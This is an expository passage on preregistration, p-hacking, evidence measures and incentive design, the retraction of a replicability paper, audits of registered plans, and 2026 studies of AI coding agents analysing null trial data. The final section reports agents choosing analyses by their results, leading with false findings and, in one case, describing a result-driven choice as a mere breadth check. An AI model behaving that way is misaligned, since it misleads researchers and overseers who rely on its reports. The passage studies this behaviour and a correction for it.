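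The proof uses differential privacy, a limit on how much any single record can affect the output. For a holdout of *n* records and noise level σ, the limit is 2*B*/(σ*n*), so a larger holdout or more noise allows more answers. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) calls two properties of such limits crucial: composition (the leaks from successive answers add up in a known way) and post-processing (nothing the analyst later does with an answer makes it leak more). According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses that the reusable holdout can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size.

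This rule doesn't require a list of plans or knowledge of who filed them, because the budget belongs to the data set and sixteen aliases would all draw on the same one. It covers alternative readings of a loose plan if the agent has to put each reading to the program as a question. The rule requires a holdout that nobody can train on and that the agent has never seen, which rules out most public benchmarks. It also makes the program's answers less precise. In the running example, it would miss the main problem, because a model trained from a lucky seed may really be more accurate on all the test questions, including the hidden ones, even though the recipe that produced it is no better than the old one.

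*Screening p-Hackers* (Echenique and He, 2021) models a data owner, such as a statistical agency, that adds noise to its data before publication by flipping each yes-or-no entry of every explanatory variable with probability *q*. A separate policymaker then tests any proposed explanation on the original data. An expert has two candidates, one of which is true. A hacker knows nothing, freely searches an unlimited number of variables, and picks one that matches the outcome perfectly in the released data. That variable also matches perfectly in the original data with probability (1 − *q*)^N for *N* people. With 100 people and 5% noise, the hacker succeeds 0.6% of the time. The expert can still tell the two candidates apart, because in the released data the true one matches about 95 people and the false one about five.

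Although this model has no direct penalty for searching, the noise penalises it. The policymaker still has to limit the number of submissions, because a hacker who could submit 170 different proposals would expect to get one through.

### Evidence as a bet

E-values measure evidence on a scale that makes it easier to account for many plans. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) defines an e-value as a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no effect. It works like the payout from a $1 bet against "no effect". If there is no effect, the bet can pay $20 or more at most one time in twenty, since otherwise the average payout would exceed $1. Announcing an effect whenever the e-value reaches 20 is therefore a 5% test.

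A crude e-value equals 20 if p ≤ 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent files sixteen plans for useless changes and averages their e-values. Each has an expected value of at most 1, so the average does too, even if the plans share data. If one plan succeeds by luck, the average is only 20/16 = 1.25. Suppose the agent instead reports only the largest of the sixteen values. If the plans are independent, at least one succeeds 56% of the time, so the largest value has an expected value of 0.56 × 20 = 11.2 and is not an e-value.

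Averaging includes Bonferroni as a special case. If each bet pays 320 when p ≤ 0.05/16 and nothing otherwise, one success brings the average to exactly 20.

E-values can also grow gradually with the evidence. For a z-score, one choice is exp(λz − λ²/2), with λ fixed in advance. Setting λ = 2.45 lets the e-value reach 20 at the lowest possible z-score, which is also 2.45, compared with 1.64 for an ordinary one-sided test. A test with 80% power at the ordinary threshold has 52% at this one. In return, the agent may continue testing, because e-values from successive batches of fresh data multiply and the product keeps its guarantee whenever the agent stops. An agent can repeat the same experiment indefinitely, as in Yamada's infinite re-experimenting, provided that the product includes every disappointing round.

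*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) calls such a running record an e-process and explains how to treat its highest point. Announcing an effect when the record first reaches 20 is still a 5% test. But to use the peak as an e-value, for example to average it with other e-values, an agent has to discount it first. One valid discount turns a peak of *y* into √*y* − 1, so a peak of 100 counts as 9 and a peak of 441 counts as 20.

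### Charging when the agent files

Averaging works only if the average includes the failures, which the agent would rather leave out. In *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, Kasy and Spiess (2024) study an analyst who can hide results but can't lie about those they report. They show that a decision rule works with such an analyst only if reporting more results never makes the analyst worse off.

A correction based on *reported* plans fails this condition, because each failure the agent reports makes the threshold for its success stricter. Averaging over the reported e-values also fails it. The harness should instead count plans when the agent files them, divide by that count and score every missing result as zero, so that the agent gains nothing by hiding a failure. This agrees with the optimal test that Kasy and Spiess derive, in which the analyst registers a valid test of all the data that might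 arrive and the reader assumes the worst about anything unreported.

Assuming the worst reduces statistical power. In their example, an experiment runs at two sites and the reader doesn't know which sites produced data. The first site produces data with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. If the reader tests whatever the analyst reports, an analyst with data from both sites can report either site or the two combined, and gets a false positive about 11% of the time at a nominal 5%. If the reader requires data from both sites, a real effect can be detected only in the 45% of cases in which both produce data. A test that uses the first site alone is less sensitive but can be run 90% of the time. Preregistration helps because the analyst knows which data will exist and can commit to the best valid test for them before seeing any results.

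The registered test must assign a decision to every possible set of results, so this approach also rules out loose plans. It doesn't prevent an analyst from looking at the data before registering the plan, or from filing the other fifteen plans, each in a separate registry.

### Making a useless plan lose money

Bates and colleagues start from the incentives of the person who files the plan. In their main example, a company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial of a drug it knows is useless, and the regulator approves 5% of useless drugs. If approval is worth $100 million, the company would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If such companies outnumber those with effective drugs by twenty to one, and the regulator approves 80% of effective drugs, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless.

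An agent whose treatment has no real effect will be deterred from testing it only if the reward for approval, multiplied by the chance α of passing anyway, is no more than the cost of trying. Bates and colleagues apply this to the US drug regulator, the FDA, using a trial cost of $50 million. Requiring two significant trials lets a placebo through 0.0625% of the time, so testing one is unprofitable unless approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one success out of two trials were enough, that threshold would fall to about $1 billion.

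Suppose a reported discovery earns an agent $10,000 and an experiment costs $1. At the 5% threshold, a plan to test a useless change brings in $500 on average. Filing such plans becomes unprofitable only at a threshold of 0.0001, which cuts the power of an experiment of the same size from 80% to 11%. A larger experiment costs more, so the threshold can be slightly looser. An experiment three times as large, at $3 and a threshold of 0.0003, restores the 80% power and still deters plans for useless changes.

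Setting this threshold requires knowing the reward. An institution that also controls the payment can use e-values to avoid this requirement. The agent chooses any valid e-value in advance, and the institution pays the cost of the run multiplied by that e-value. A useless change then earns back no more than its cost on average, whichever e-value the agent chooses. An agent that could gain at most $10,000 from a $1 run will choose the all-or-nothing bet that pays $10,000 with probability 0.0001 when there is no effect, which is the same as the strict threshold. Chugg and colleagues extend the scheme to agents that stop when they like and collect payments along the way. For a $1 entry cost, the institution could pay $50 when the evidence first reaches 100 and another $5,000 when it reaches 10,000. If the change has no effect, the evidence reaches those levels at most 1% and 0.01% of the time,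 so each payment costs the institution at most 50 cents on average.

These schemes work without counting plans or identifying the agent, because each plan has to earn back its own cost. A thousand plans for useless changes lose money just as one does, even if they are registered under different names. A loose plan defeats these schemes, however, because the agent can try other readings of it without paying for another run. If a $1 run can be read in 32 ways and the threshold is 0.0001, a useless change could earn up to $32 on average.

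The schemes also assume that the agent cares about the money and knows whether its idea works. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know this about their drugs. An agent that believes one in ten of its ideas is real would pay $3 to test every one. The strict threshold would still protect readers, because out of 100,000 such ideas, about 8,000 real ones and 27 useless ones would succeed. A harder problem is that the reward for a research finding may be a job or a reputation, and few institutions control all of it.

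### The price of a hidden run

Hidden runs undermine a charge for each plan only if they cost less than official runs. Suppose the agent uses a spare machine to search for seeds that pass by luck, and files a plan when it finds one. At a threshold of 0.0001, it needs 10,000 tries on average. If each try costs $1, the search costs $10,000, which equals the reward. If each try costs ten cents on the spare machine, the search costs $1,000 and is very profitable. The threshold therefore has to be based on the lowest price at which the agent could run the experiment anywhere, which the harness does not record.

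Charging a fee to file is much less robust. If each plan costs $500 in total, the threshold is 5%, and a passing result pays $10,000, an agent that follows the rules only breaks even on average when it tests a useless change. An agent that runs hidden pilots can spend about $20 to find random seeds that make the change look useful, pay the $500 once, and collect the $10,000.

Economists have studied what readers should believe when they know that hidden runs are possible. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014), a sender gathers evidence in private and can hide unfavourable results, but can still persuade by showing enough favourable ones, provided that each is precise enough. At the prices above, with a $10,000 reward and $1 tests at the 5% level, a reader might want about 500 successes. A useless change takes 20 tries on average for each success, so 500 would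 cost as much as the reward. A real effect with 80% power would produce them for about $625. The single $3 test separates the two for far less money, since a real change passes it after $3.75 worth of tries on average, while a useless one still needs about $10,000 worth.

Suspicion of this kind can improve the evidence. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) finds that researchers have to do more research when nobody can observe their effort, and that in equilibrium they disclose everything. This leaves the researcher worse off, but society may benefit from the extra work, so compulsory disclosure can do harm. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) finds that when experiments are private, the receiver gets better information but is persuaded less often than when they are public.

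These results are unreliable when runs are nearly free. Echenique and He observe that the earlier models make hacking costly, and that a hacker with enough variables and cheap enough computing can beat any significance threshold. Cheap runs also weaken an economic argument for leniency. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2024), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, argue that journals should tolerate some manipulation when preregistered experiments are expensive, because a strict requirement would discourage research. The same requirement would discourage very little research if an experiment cost a dollar.

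Strict rules may also push a researcher towards a worse kind of cheating, faking results. *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) models a researcher who can run experiments or, at a higher cost, fake a positive result. In its numerical example, the claim is as likely to be true as false and each experiment is right 80% of the time. Without preregistration, the researcher runs up to four experiments and gives up if all of them fail. Publication quality, the probability of publishing a true claim minus that of publishing a false one, is then 0.204. One honest experiment would raise it to 0.3. But when preregistration allows only one experiment, this researcher fakes the result after a failure, because the claim is still plausible enough to make faking worthwhile, which it isn't after four failures. Quality then falls to zero.

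The model assumes that preregistration limits the researcher to one experiment, but registering several plans would remove that limit. A harness that runs the experiments itself can enforce the limit and makes inventing data much harder. An agent that still seeks guaranteed success then has a strong reason to run its pilots outside the harness.

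## Evidence from human research: a demonstration, a retraction and the audits

A year after publishing a list of ways to crack preregistration, Yamada tried to do so with four colleagues. In *Questionable research practices following pre-registration*, Ikeda, Xu and colleagues (2019) applied eight questionable research practices to a preregistered study and got statistically meaningful support for an ad hoc hypothesis. They concluded that preregistration, peer review and the way institutions evaluate researchers all need major changes.

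The demonstration shows that a registered result can be unsound, but one case can't show how often this happens. The result could be luck, and because all eight practices were used in the same study, the outcome alone can't show which of them mattered. Simmons and colleagues solved the same problem by simulating each freedom separately. Ikeda and colleagues were also trying to succeed, so we need studies that weren't designed as demonstrations to find out whether ordinary researchers do such things, deliberately or by drifting into them.

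### A retracted paper about rigour

The most embarrassing case involves some of preregistration's best-known advocates. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. One of them, Brian Nosek, directs the Center for Open Science, which runs the Open Science Framework (OSF), and another belongs to the Data Colada team. Four laboratories ran pilots, and each picked four promising effects, tested them again in a confirmatory study and submitted each effect for four replications. Spiegeloog's *Shall we do it Again* (2024), an article by two psychology students in Amsterdam, reports that 86% of the replications were significant in the predicted direction and that the effects were 97% as large as in the original studies. Protzko and colleagues attributed these results to confirmatory tests,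 large samples, preregistration and open methods.

They wrote that they had preregistered all the confirmatory tests, replications and analyses, for the individual studies and for the project as a whole, and they gave a link. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Of course its preregistered. Just give me a sec*, followed it and found two analysis plans. The 2018 plan described an analysis that appeared in the article's appendix, and the 2019 plan listed exploratory analyses that the article left out. Neither seemed to describe the replicability analysis, and the notebooks with the main results were added to the files about a year after the second plan. The students at Spiegeloog searched again in March 2024 and found a plan for analysing the replications, but none for testing the claim that rigorous methods had made the effects replicable.

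According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the project was originally registered to test the "decline effect", the idea that studying a phenomenon could make its effect shrink in later studies. One of the project's authors had proposed this idea, which would have had consequences well beyond psychology if true. The data did not support it, and the published article concentrated on replicability instead. The article did not state the original hypothesis and left most of the null results to the supplement.

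The editors warned readers about the criticisms on 11 December 2023, and UNSW's *Retracted by Nature Human Behavior* (2024) noted the retraction in an entry dated 24 September 2024. The retraction notice, which *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes, lists four concerns. The authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test. They had not preregistered the measures and analyses supporting the claim in the paper's title, although they said they had. They had chosen outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data", and they had reported data and analyses incompletely.

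In this case, a real, dated plan for one question passed as the plan for another, which doesn't quite match any of the three evasions. It didn't take sixteen plans or a vague one. A reader who saw the link but didn't open it would have assumed that the plan covered the headline claim.

The missing plan mattered because the authors could have measured replicability in several ways. They reported a rate of 86%, counting every replication that was significant in the predicted direction, including, as Hullman explains, those a laboratory ran on its own effects. Suppose a confirmatory study with 750 people in each of two groups finds a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.40. A replication of the same size that finds 0.15 is still significant, so it counts as a success even though the effect is half as large. Bak-Coleman and Devezer preferred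 to count how many independent replications fell inside the confirmatory study's interval. By that measure the rate was 71%, Spiegeloog reports.

Even if an effect never changed, only about 83% of replications would fall inside the interval from an earlier study of the same size, since both estimates vary by chance. The 71% should be judged against that figure rather than 100%, so the effects seem to have held up fairly well on either measure. But without a plan that named the measure in advance, a reader can't know whether the authors would have reported the 86% if another measure had looked better.

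The pilots raise a different problem. Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, written after she had served as a reviewer in the journal's investigation, collects three statements about them:

- The article said that the laboratories had to preregister each pilot's materials, hypotheses, exclusions and analysis plan before collecting data.
- The project's operations manual also required registration before any data collection, pilots included.
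- The earliest draft of the manuscript left it to each laboratory whether to preregister all aspects of its pilots.

Hullman searched for the pilot registrations and found only a handful. It is unclear how many ideas the laboratories tried and dropped before they settled on sixteen.

This hardly matters for any single effect, because the replications used new participants. But the article's claim was about the whole process of discovery, and the pilots could account for that entire result. In the earlier example, one idea in ten is real and a test detects 80% of real effects. If a laboratory privately tests 1,000 ideas and keeps the 125 that succeed, 64% of those are real. If it tests the 125 again, about 66 succeed, and 97% of those are real. These effects would replicate well even without registration. Hullman suspects some selection of this general kind, perhaps because the laboratories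 chose their effects knowing that others would try to replicate them.

Two reviewers, Tal Yarkoni and Malte Elson, had asked about the missing detail on the pilots before the article appeared. One commenter on Hullman's post points out that the journal therefore also knew about the problem and published the article anyway.

*Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* (Hill, 2024) quotes the authors' reply, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." According to Hullman, they attributed the retraction to mistakenly saying that they had preregistered a couple of the main analyses. She objects that they had misrepresented much more than that. One of the two critics, commenting under her post, also rejects the description of the affair as an embarrassing mistake, and says that the editors left the authors free to submit a new paper. Another comment quotes the authors' plans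 for that paper, in which they say they are "quite interested to learn more about the pilot phase", which their own laboratories had run.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who runs the blog where Hullman posted, thinks that the team had incompatible goals from the start, with some members hoping to confirm paranormal hypotheses and others wanting to expose work that wouldn't replicate, but that they could all publish evidence in favour of scientific reform. That seems plausible, and it makes the case more worrying as a guide to ordinary practice, since a team can depart from its plan over five years without anyone deciding to cheat. Gelman also remarks that if journals retracted every paper with unsupported causal claims, missing preregistrations and internal contradictions, they would retract enormous numbers every month.

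Without the dated files, Bak-Coleman and Devezer could not have shown what the project was originally for. But these two outsiders had to read the files closely after publication, the investigation that followed took more than seven months, and few articles get that much attention.

### How much the plans leave open

Bakker and colleagues measured how loose ordinary plans are. In August 2016 they drew random samples of public Open Science Framework plans that used one of two templates. The unstructured template gave authors almost no guidance. The structured one had 26 questions on topics such as sampling, variables, exclusions and statistical models. After they dropped one plan that its authors had withdrawn, 53 unstructured plans and 52 structured ones remained.

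The coders scored each plan on 29 researcher degrees of freedom. A plan got 0 if it did nothing to restrict a choice, 1 if it restricted the choice partly, and 2 if it settled the choice in a way that another person could reproduce. To get a 3, it also had to rule out doing anything else. For outliers, for example, a 2 required an objective definition and a method for dealing with them. Two people coded every plan independently and then discussed their disagreements.

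The median score out of 3 was 0.57 for unstructured plans and 0.81 for structured ones. The difference is large by the usual standards, but even the typical structured plan's average score per choice was below the level for a partial restriction. The best plan in either group scored 1.47. The table lists some of the choices that matter most for p-hacking.

| Choice | Unstructured: left fully open | Unstructured: settled | Structured: left fully open | Structured: settled |
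|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 81% | 0% | 29% | 6% |
| Outliers | 85% | 9% | 58% | 23% |
| Whom to include in the analysis | 45% | 28% | 15% | 35% |
| How to score the main outcome | 57% | 11% | 44% | 10% |
| Statistical model | 38% | 23% | 2% | 33% |
| When to stop collecting data | 57% | 4% | 35% | 6% |

(The remaining plans restricted the choice partly, apart from one structured plan to which the coders thought the questions about missing data and stopping did not apply.)

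The structured template worked best where it included a direct question. It had one about missing data, and 29% of structured plans ignored the matter, compared with 81% of unstructured plans. It had no question about what authors would do if the data violated the assumptions of their statistical test, and 85% of structured plans left that open. It also let authors promise "at least" a certain number of participants, which allowed them to look at the results and then keep collecting data. Some authors attached their analysis scripts to structured plans, but none did so with the unstructured template. A script is probably the tightest plan available, because someone has to decide how to handle outliers before it can run.

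The row on stopping is also relevant to Yamada's infinite re-experimenting. The coders gave the same scores to a related item, on whether the sampling plan left room for running several small studies, and only about one plan in twenty ruled this out.

A later study in *Psychological Methods* had coders rate 300 preregistrations from psychology and concluded that many gave too little information, especially those using the short template of the AsPredicted registry. Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, disputes this. He helped to design AsPredicted, so he has a stake, but his main objection is easy to check. About 85% of the OSF plans in the sample came from the Preregistration Challenge, a contest in which the Center for Open Science screened plans for completeness, let authors revise them, and paid $1,000 when the finished study appeared.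 The AsPredicted plans came from ordinary published papers. The study therefore compared mostly screened plans with unscreened ones, and did not mention the screening.

The same objection partly applies to Bakker and colleagues, whose structured template was the contest's own form. They acknowledge that researchers were not randomly assigned to templates, and that people who wanted to keep their options open may have preferred the looser one. The gap between 0.57 and 0.81 may therefore reflect who used each template as much as the questions it asked. But this selection makes the low scores harder to explain away, because even among the structured plans, written by people who hoped to win a prize and had detailed instructions, fewer than one in four settled what to do about outliers.

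Simonsohn also thinks that such coding is too strict. A preregistration, in his view, has one job, which is to help a reader tell planned analyses from unplanned ones, and a long document does this badly because nobody reads it. (The team that coded the 300 plans wrote 6,247 words for its own.) He examines the AsPredicted plan with the worst rating, the equivalent of 8 out of 100. It states these things:

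- Circling the word "we" instead of "I" in a text improves spatial recall, especially among white participants.
- The outcome is the number of items that a participant places correctly.
- There are two conditions.
- The analysis is a two-by-two model followed by simple effects.
- The target is 130 participants.

According to Simonsohn, this plan rules out all four kinds of p-hacking that he and his colleagues simulated in 2011. The researcher can't swap outcomes, drop a condition or add a covariate, and stopping slightly above or below 130 barely changes the false-positive rate. Simonsohn concedes that the plan omits rules for excluding participants and describes the analysis too vaguely.

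The dispute is about what readers should infer when a plan leaves something out. The coders of the 300 plans marked a plan down if it didn't state its significance level or whether the test was two-sided. Simonsohn replies that nearly every published test in behavioural science is two-sided at 5%, so readers already know. All 105 of Bakker and colleagues' plans scored zero on switching to another primary outcome because none explicitly ruled it out, and Bakker and colleagues concede that authors may have thought this went without saying. But they add that when a plan doesn't mention outliers, the researcher could intend to keep them all or to decide later.

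Simonsohn seems right only where a convention exists. If a researcher registers a plan without a significance level and then reports a one-sided test at 10%, readers will be surprised and ask why. But hardly anyone will notice if the same researcher drops three participants for slow responses, because many papers do this and there is no standard cut-off. Two such choices left open, with two reasonable options each, allow four analyses.

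### How often articles depart from their plans

Even a precise plan offers no protection if the article ignores it. Van den Akker and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, compared the hypotheses in 459 preregistrations with those in the resulting articles. In 52% of the studies they could assess for this, the article omitted at least one registered hypothesis. In 57% it added at least one that was not in the plan, and in 18% it changed a hypothesis's direction. Overall, 60% of the studies had at least one such discrepancy. Because that total is only slightly higher than the first two percentages, at least 170 studies must have both omitted a registered hypothesis and added a new one.

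One result counts against reading those numbers as a sign of large-scale plan-shopping. If researchers were replacing failed hypotheses with successful ones, the added and altered hypotheses should be significant more often than the rest. Van den Akker and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find sufficient evidence for it. For the other kinds of discrepancy, including omissions, they probably had too few cases to tell. Omissions would do the most harm, because registering five predictions in one plan and reporting only the one that worked has the same effect as registering several plans and reporting only the one that worked.

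The counts also depend on what the coders take to be a hypothesis. When pairs of coders working for Bakker and colleagues counted the hypotheses in the same plan, they agreed only 14% of the time. A plan might predict that a treatment improves memory "in both age groups", which could be one hypothesis or two. If the article then discusses only the younger group, one coder may see an omission where another sees a change of emphasis. Some of the 52% and the 57% must come from this ambiguity, though nobody could say how much without coding the same studies again under different rules. The ambiguity is also a defect in the plans, because authors can exploit it.

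Replication studies had fewer discrepancies than original ones. This makes sense because a researcher repeating someone else's experiment inherits its hypothesis and can't easily reword it.

Researchers can depart from a registered plan without evading it. Bakker and colleagues revised their own preregistration until a member of the coding team gave it full marks, and they still had to depart from it. Their first random draw of 250 plans produced only 31 usable unstructured ones, so they drew another 250. They also renamed their main score at a reviewer's suggestion and added an unregistered multiplicity correction, which cut the number of significant differences between templates from 14 to 5. They reported each change, so readers can judge them.

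The experiment described in *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, is at the other extreme. The published results read as though the study had worked as planned, but a reader who compared the article with the preregistration found that the successful results were not the ones the plan had called for. The plan was too vague to be useful, and the authors either didn't follow it or didn't report what happened when they did. The post counts this, with some irony, as a success for preregistration because the plan made the problem visible, though that depends on someone reading the plan, as it did with Protzko and colleagues.

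### Plans that never reach an article

An audit that starts from published articles can detect plans that are loose, broken or missing, but not multiple registration, because the one article that is published matches its plan exactly. Van den Akker and colleagues would have found nothing omitted, added or reversed in such an article, and Bakker and colleagues could have given its plan the highest score.

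Bakker and colleagues started from the registry, but they scored the text of the plans. They removed five items from a list of 34 researcher degrees of freedom because nobody can judge those five from a preregistration alone. One was failing to report "failed studies", and another was misrepresenting the preregistration, as Protzko and colleagues did.

Of the 60 unstructured plans they had drawn, six linked to the same project as another plan. This is weak evidence of evasion, because the second random draw may have picked some of the same projects as the first, and one project can have several registrations for good reasons, such as a series of different experiments. For a proper count, an auditor could start by grouping similar plans by the same people, then find out which ones led to an article and check whether the article mentions the others.

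A registry can do part of this automatically, as Simonsohn describes for AsPredicted. Nobody can modify a plan after filing, and the record shows which co-authors approved it. Algorithms compare plans and flag those that are excessively similar. If researchers register similar studies within days of each other, the site bundles the plans and links each one to the rest. If a researcher filed sixteen variants in one afternoon and reported the best, readers who opened its plan would find links to the other fifteen. Plans filed on the OSF with the AsPredicted template don't get these checks.

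Bundling targets multiple registration directly, but an author can get around it by waiting a few weeks between filings, describing the same experiment in different words, or putting half of the plans on another site. Waiting adds little delay for a psychologist who has to recruit a new sample for each study, because the studies take weeks anyway. The links also help only if a reader follows them, and the reviewers of the Protzko paper apparently didn't check even the one link they had.

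Discarded plans are harder to count when they are private. When Bakker and colleagues asked the managers of AsPredicted to take part in their study in 2016, the managers answered that the site would not release its public preregistrations until that December, which was too late. The OSF samples likewise came only from plans that were already public. An auditor who works from public records will tend to miss a discarded plan if its author can keep it private, and a researcher with fifteen failures has a strong reason to do so. But a plan without an article isn't proof of wrongdoing, because the funding may have run out, the student may have left, or a journal may have rejected the null result.

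Unreported pilots leave even less evidence, because there may be no filing at all. Unless someone inspects a laboratory's records, the main way to find out about them is to ask researchers. Bakker and colleagues cite a survey on related practices, in which 63% of respondents admitted failing to report all of a study's outcome measures, 28% admitted leaving out conditions, and 38% admitted deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how it would affect the results. Respondents were admitting to ever having done these things, so the figures don't give the share of studies affected. They do show that the habits behind unreported pilots were common among researchers who had to pay for every participant.

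## Experiments with AI agents that choose their own analysis

Unlike most human researchers, an AI agent leaves a log of the commands it ran, and anyone with the same model, instructions and data can run it again from the start. In 2026 several teams used these logs and reruns to study agents that look at the data before choosing an analysis. Such an agent is in the same position as one that can run unlimited pilots, because it doesn't commit to an analysis until it has seen results.

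### One compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of an imaginary programme meant to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites, and a random half of the people at each site joined the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no true effect on any outcome.

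The researchers gave the data to a coding agent, which writes and runs its own programs, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. They told it to explore freely, but also to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives. A codebook set the general method, a regression of an outcome on the treatment, but the agent could choose the outcome, the date, the group of participants and the variables to adjust for.

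| Agent | Reports that led with p ≤ 0.05 | Tests the agent counted (median) | Opening says that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 54% |

(The last two columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result.)

Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 obvious tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant 60% of the time. Luna's 98% corresponds to about 76 independent tests, which an agent can easily reach by trying subgroups and adjustments. Opus counted the most tests but led with a significant result least often, so the amount of searching doesn't explain the differences between agents.

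The percentages are based on the p-value at the head of each report, so a careful reader might be misled less often than the percentages suggest. Sonnet and Opus frequently wrote in their opening lines that the finding didn't survive a correction or was consistent with chance. A program that collects only the p-values would miss these disclaimers. If we leave out the reports that had them, about a quarter of Sonnet's reports and a quarter of Opus's still led with a false finding, compared with roughly 72% for Sol and 97% for Luna.

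The analyses themselves were sound. In a companion simulation, the researchers ran the programs Luna had written for its chosen analyses on new data sets that contained no real effect. The programs gave false positives 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, which agrees with the earlier calculation for pilots on separate data.

### Replaying the agent

Fresh data are not always available. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore propose a way to correct the p-value from the data the agent has already searched. It works as follows:

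1. The agent analyses the full data set, saves a program that computes its p-value, and states which model it used and which hypothesis it tested. Call this p-value *u*.
2. The auditor draws many random subsamples, say 200 of the 2,000 participants, and runs the saved program on each. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is *u* or less.
3. The auditor resets the agent and runs it again on one subsample at a time, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run.
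4. After each replay, the agent first states its own analysis. It then reads the description of the original one and judges whether the two match.
5. The auditor works out how often the agent chose the original analysis again, separately for favourable subsamples (a₁) and unfavourable ones (a₀).

The corrected p-value is

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If there is no effect, a fraction *u* of all data sets are favourable. The denominator is therefore the overall chance that the agent chooses this analysis, and the numerator is the chance that the data are favourable and the agent chooses it. Their ratio is the fraction of data sets with a p-value this small among those on which the agent would have reported this analysis. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable data, the p-value stays at *u*.

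The corrected p-value divided by *u* is the selection multiplier, λ. It is the ratio of how often the agent chooses the analysis when the result looks favourable to how often it chooses it overall. An agent that always reported the smallest of *k* independent p-values would get a corrected value of 1 − (1 − u)^k, the same formula as for *k* filed plans. But here the auditor doesn't need to know *k*, or anything else about how the agent searched.

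The researchers first tried the method on a simple program whose behavior they knew. The program tested six true null hypotheses and reported the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, which gives a false positive 22% of the time. The corrected test gave a false positive 4.2% of the time with 100 replays on each kind of subsample, and 6.0% of the time with 1,000.

They then replayed Luna 640 times for each of its analyses of the simulated trials, and the false-positive rate fell from 98% to 5.1%. They also used data from three published economics experiments, on a workplace wellness scheme, financial information for mothers and ethical shopping, and added a random treatment that did nothing to each dataset. In these data, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

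These results are encouraging but imprecise. The 5.1% is 5 of 99 analyses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. For 19 of the 99, no replay chose the original analysis. The method can't compute a correction in that case and treats the result as not significant, which accounts for part of the fall in the rate. Where Luna chose the same analysis on both kinds of subsample, the median multiplier was 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19.

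The correction also misses real effects. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points after 12 months, a test of this outcome, chosen in advance, detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test detected it about half the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%. The comparison slightly favours the advance plan, since whoever wrote it knew which outcome the programme affected.

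The proof behind the method depends on several assumptions:

- The analysis would have a valid p-value if someone had fixed it in advance.
- The data consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries.
- Nobody revised the prompt after seeing results.
- The agent describes its analysis truthfully and judges matches correctly.
- The agent chooses the original analysis often enough for the replays to find it again.
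- The agent favours significant results at least as strongly on small subsamples as on the full data.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. A pattern that the agent notices in data from 2,000 people may not show up in data from 200, and the replays would then understate the selection. Running more replays would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

The subsamples also have to be a small part of the data. The agent chose this analysis on the original data set, so that data set probably has features that favour the choice, and large subsamples would share them. This can shift the measured chance of choosing the analysis by at most √((m/2n) × ln(1/ρ)), where each subsample has *m* of the *n* units and ρ is the probability that the agent chooses the analysis. With a tenth of the data, the limit is 0.19 for an analysis that the agent chooses half of the time and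 0.48 for one that it chooses one time in a hundred. These are worst cases, but the limits are so large that the simulations are better evidence than the theorem for subsamples of this size.

### Two old data sets

Gunsilius and colleagues also replayed Luna on two data sets that economists and sociologists have long argued over. The first comes from surveys that asked 154,921 people in 46 countries whether their government should be responsible for areas such as jobs, health care and support for the unemployed. In the prompt, an imaginary team working with pro-immigration groups asked for the most compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna ran the same regression on six of the survey questions and led with support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate", although the client was hoping for a different result. A country with 10 percentage points more immigrants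 had 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

The replays suggest that the results influenced Luna's choice of analysis, although in its log it described the other regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". On random sets of 16 countries, Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The multiplier is 2.42 and the corrected p-value is 0.030, so the finding remains significant.

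The second data set comes from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. It covers 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The researchers asked Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Luna reported that the increase had added 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger's estimate from a similar regression was 2.30 (p = 0.055).

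In about 3,000 replays on 150 restaurants each, Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The multiplier is 1.72, and the corrected p-value is

0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.0719) ≈ 0.043

Because the number of replays is limited, the researchers judge significance by an upper bound on this figure. The bound is 0.052, so the finding is just short of statistically significant.

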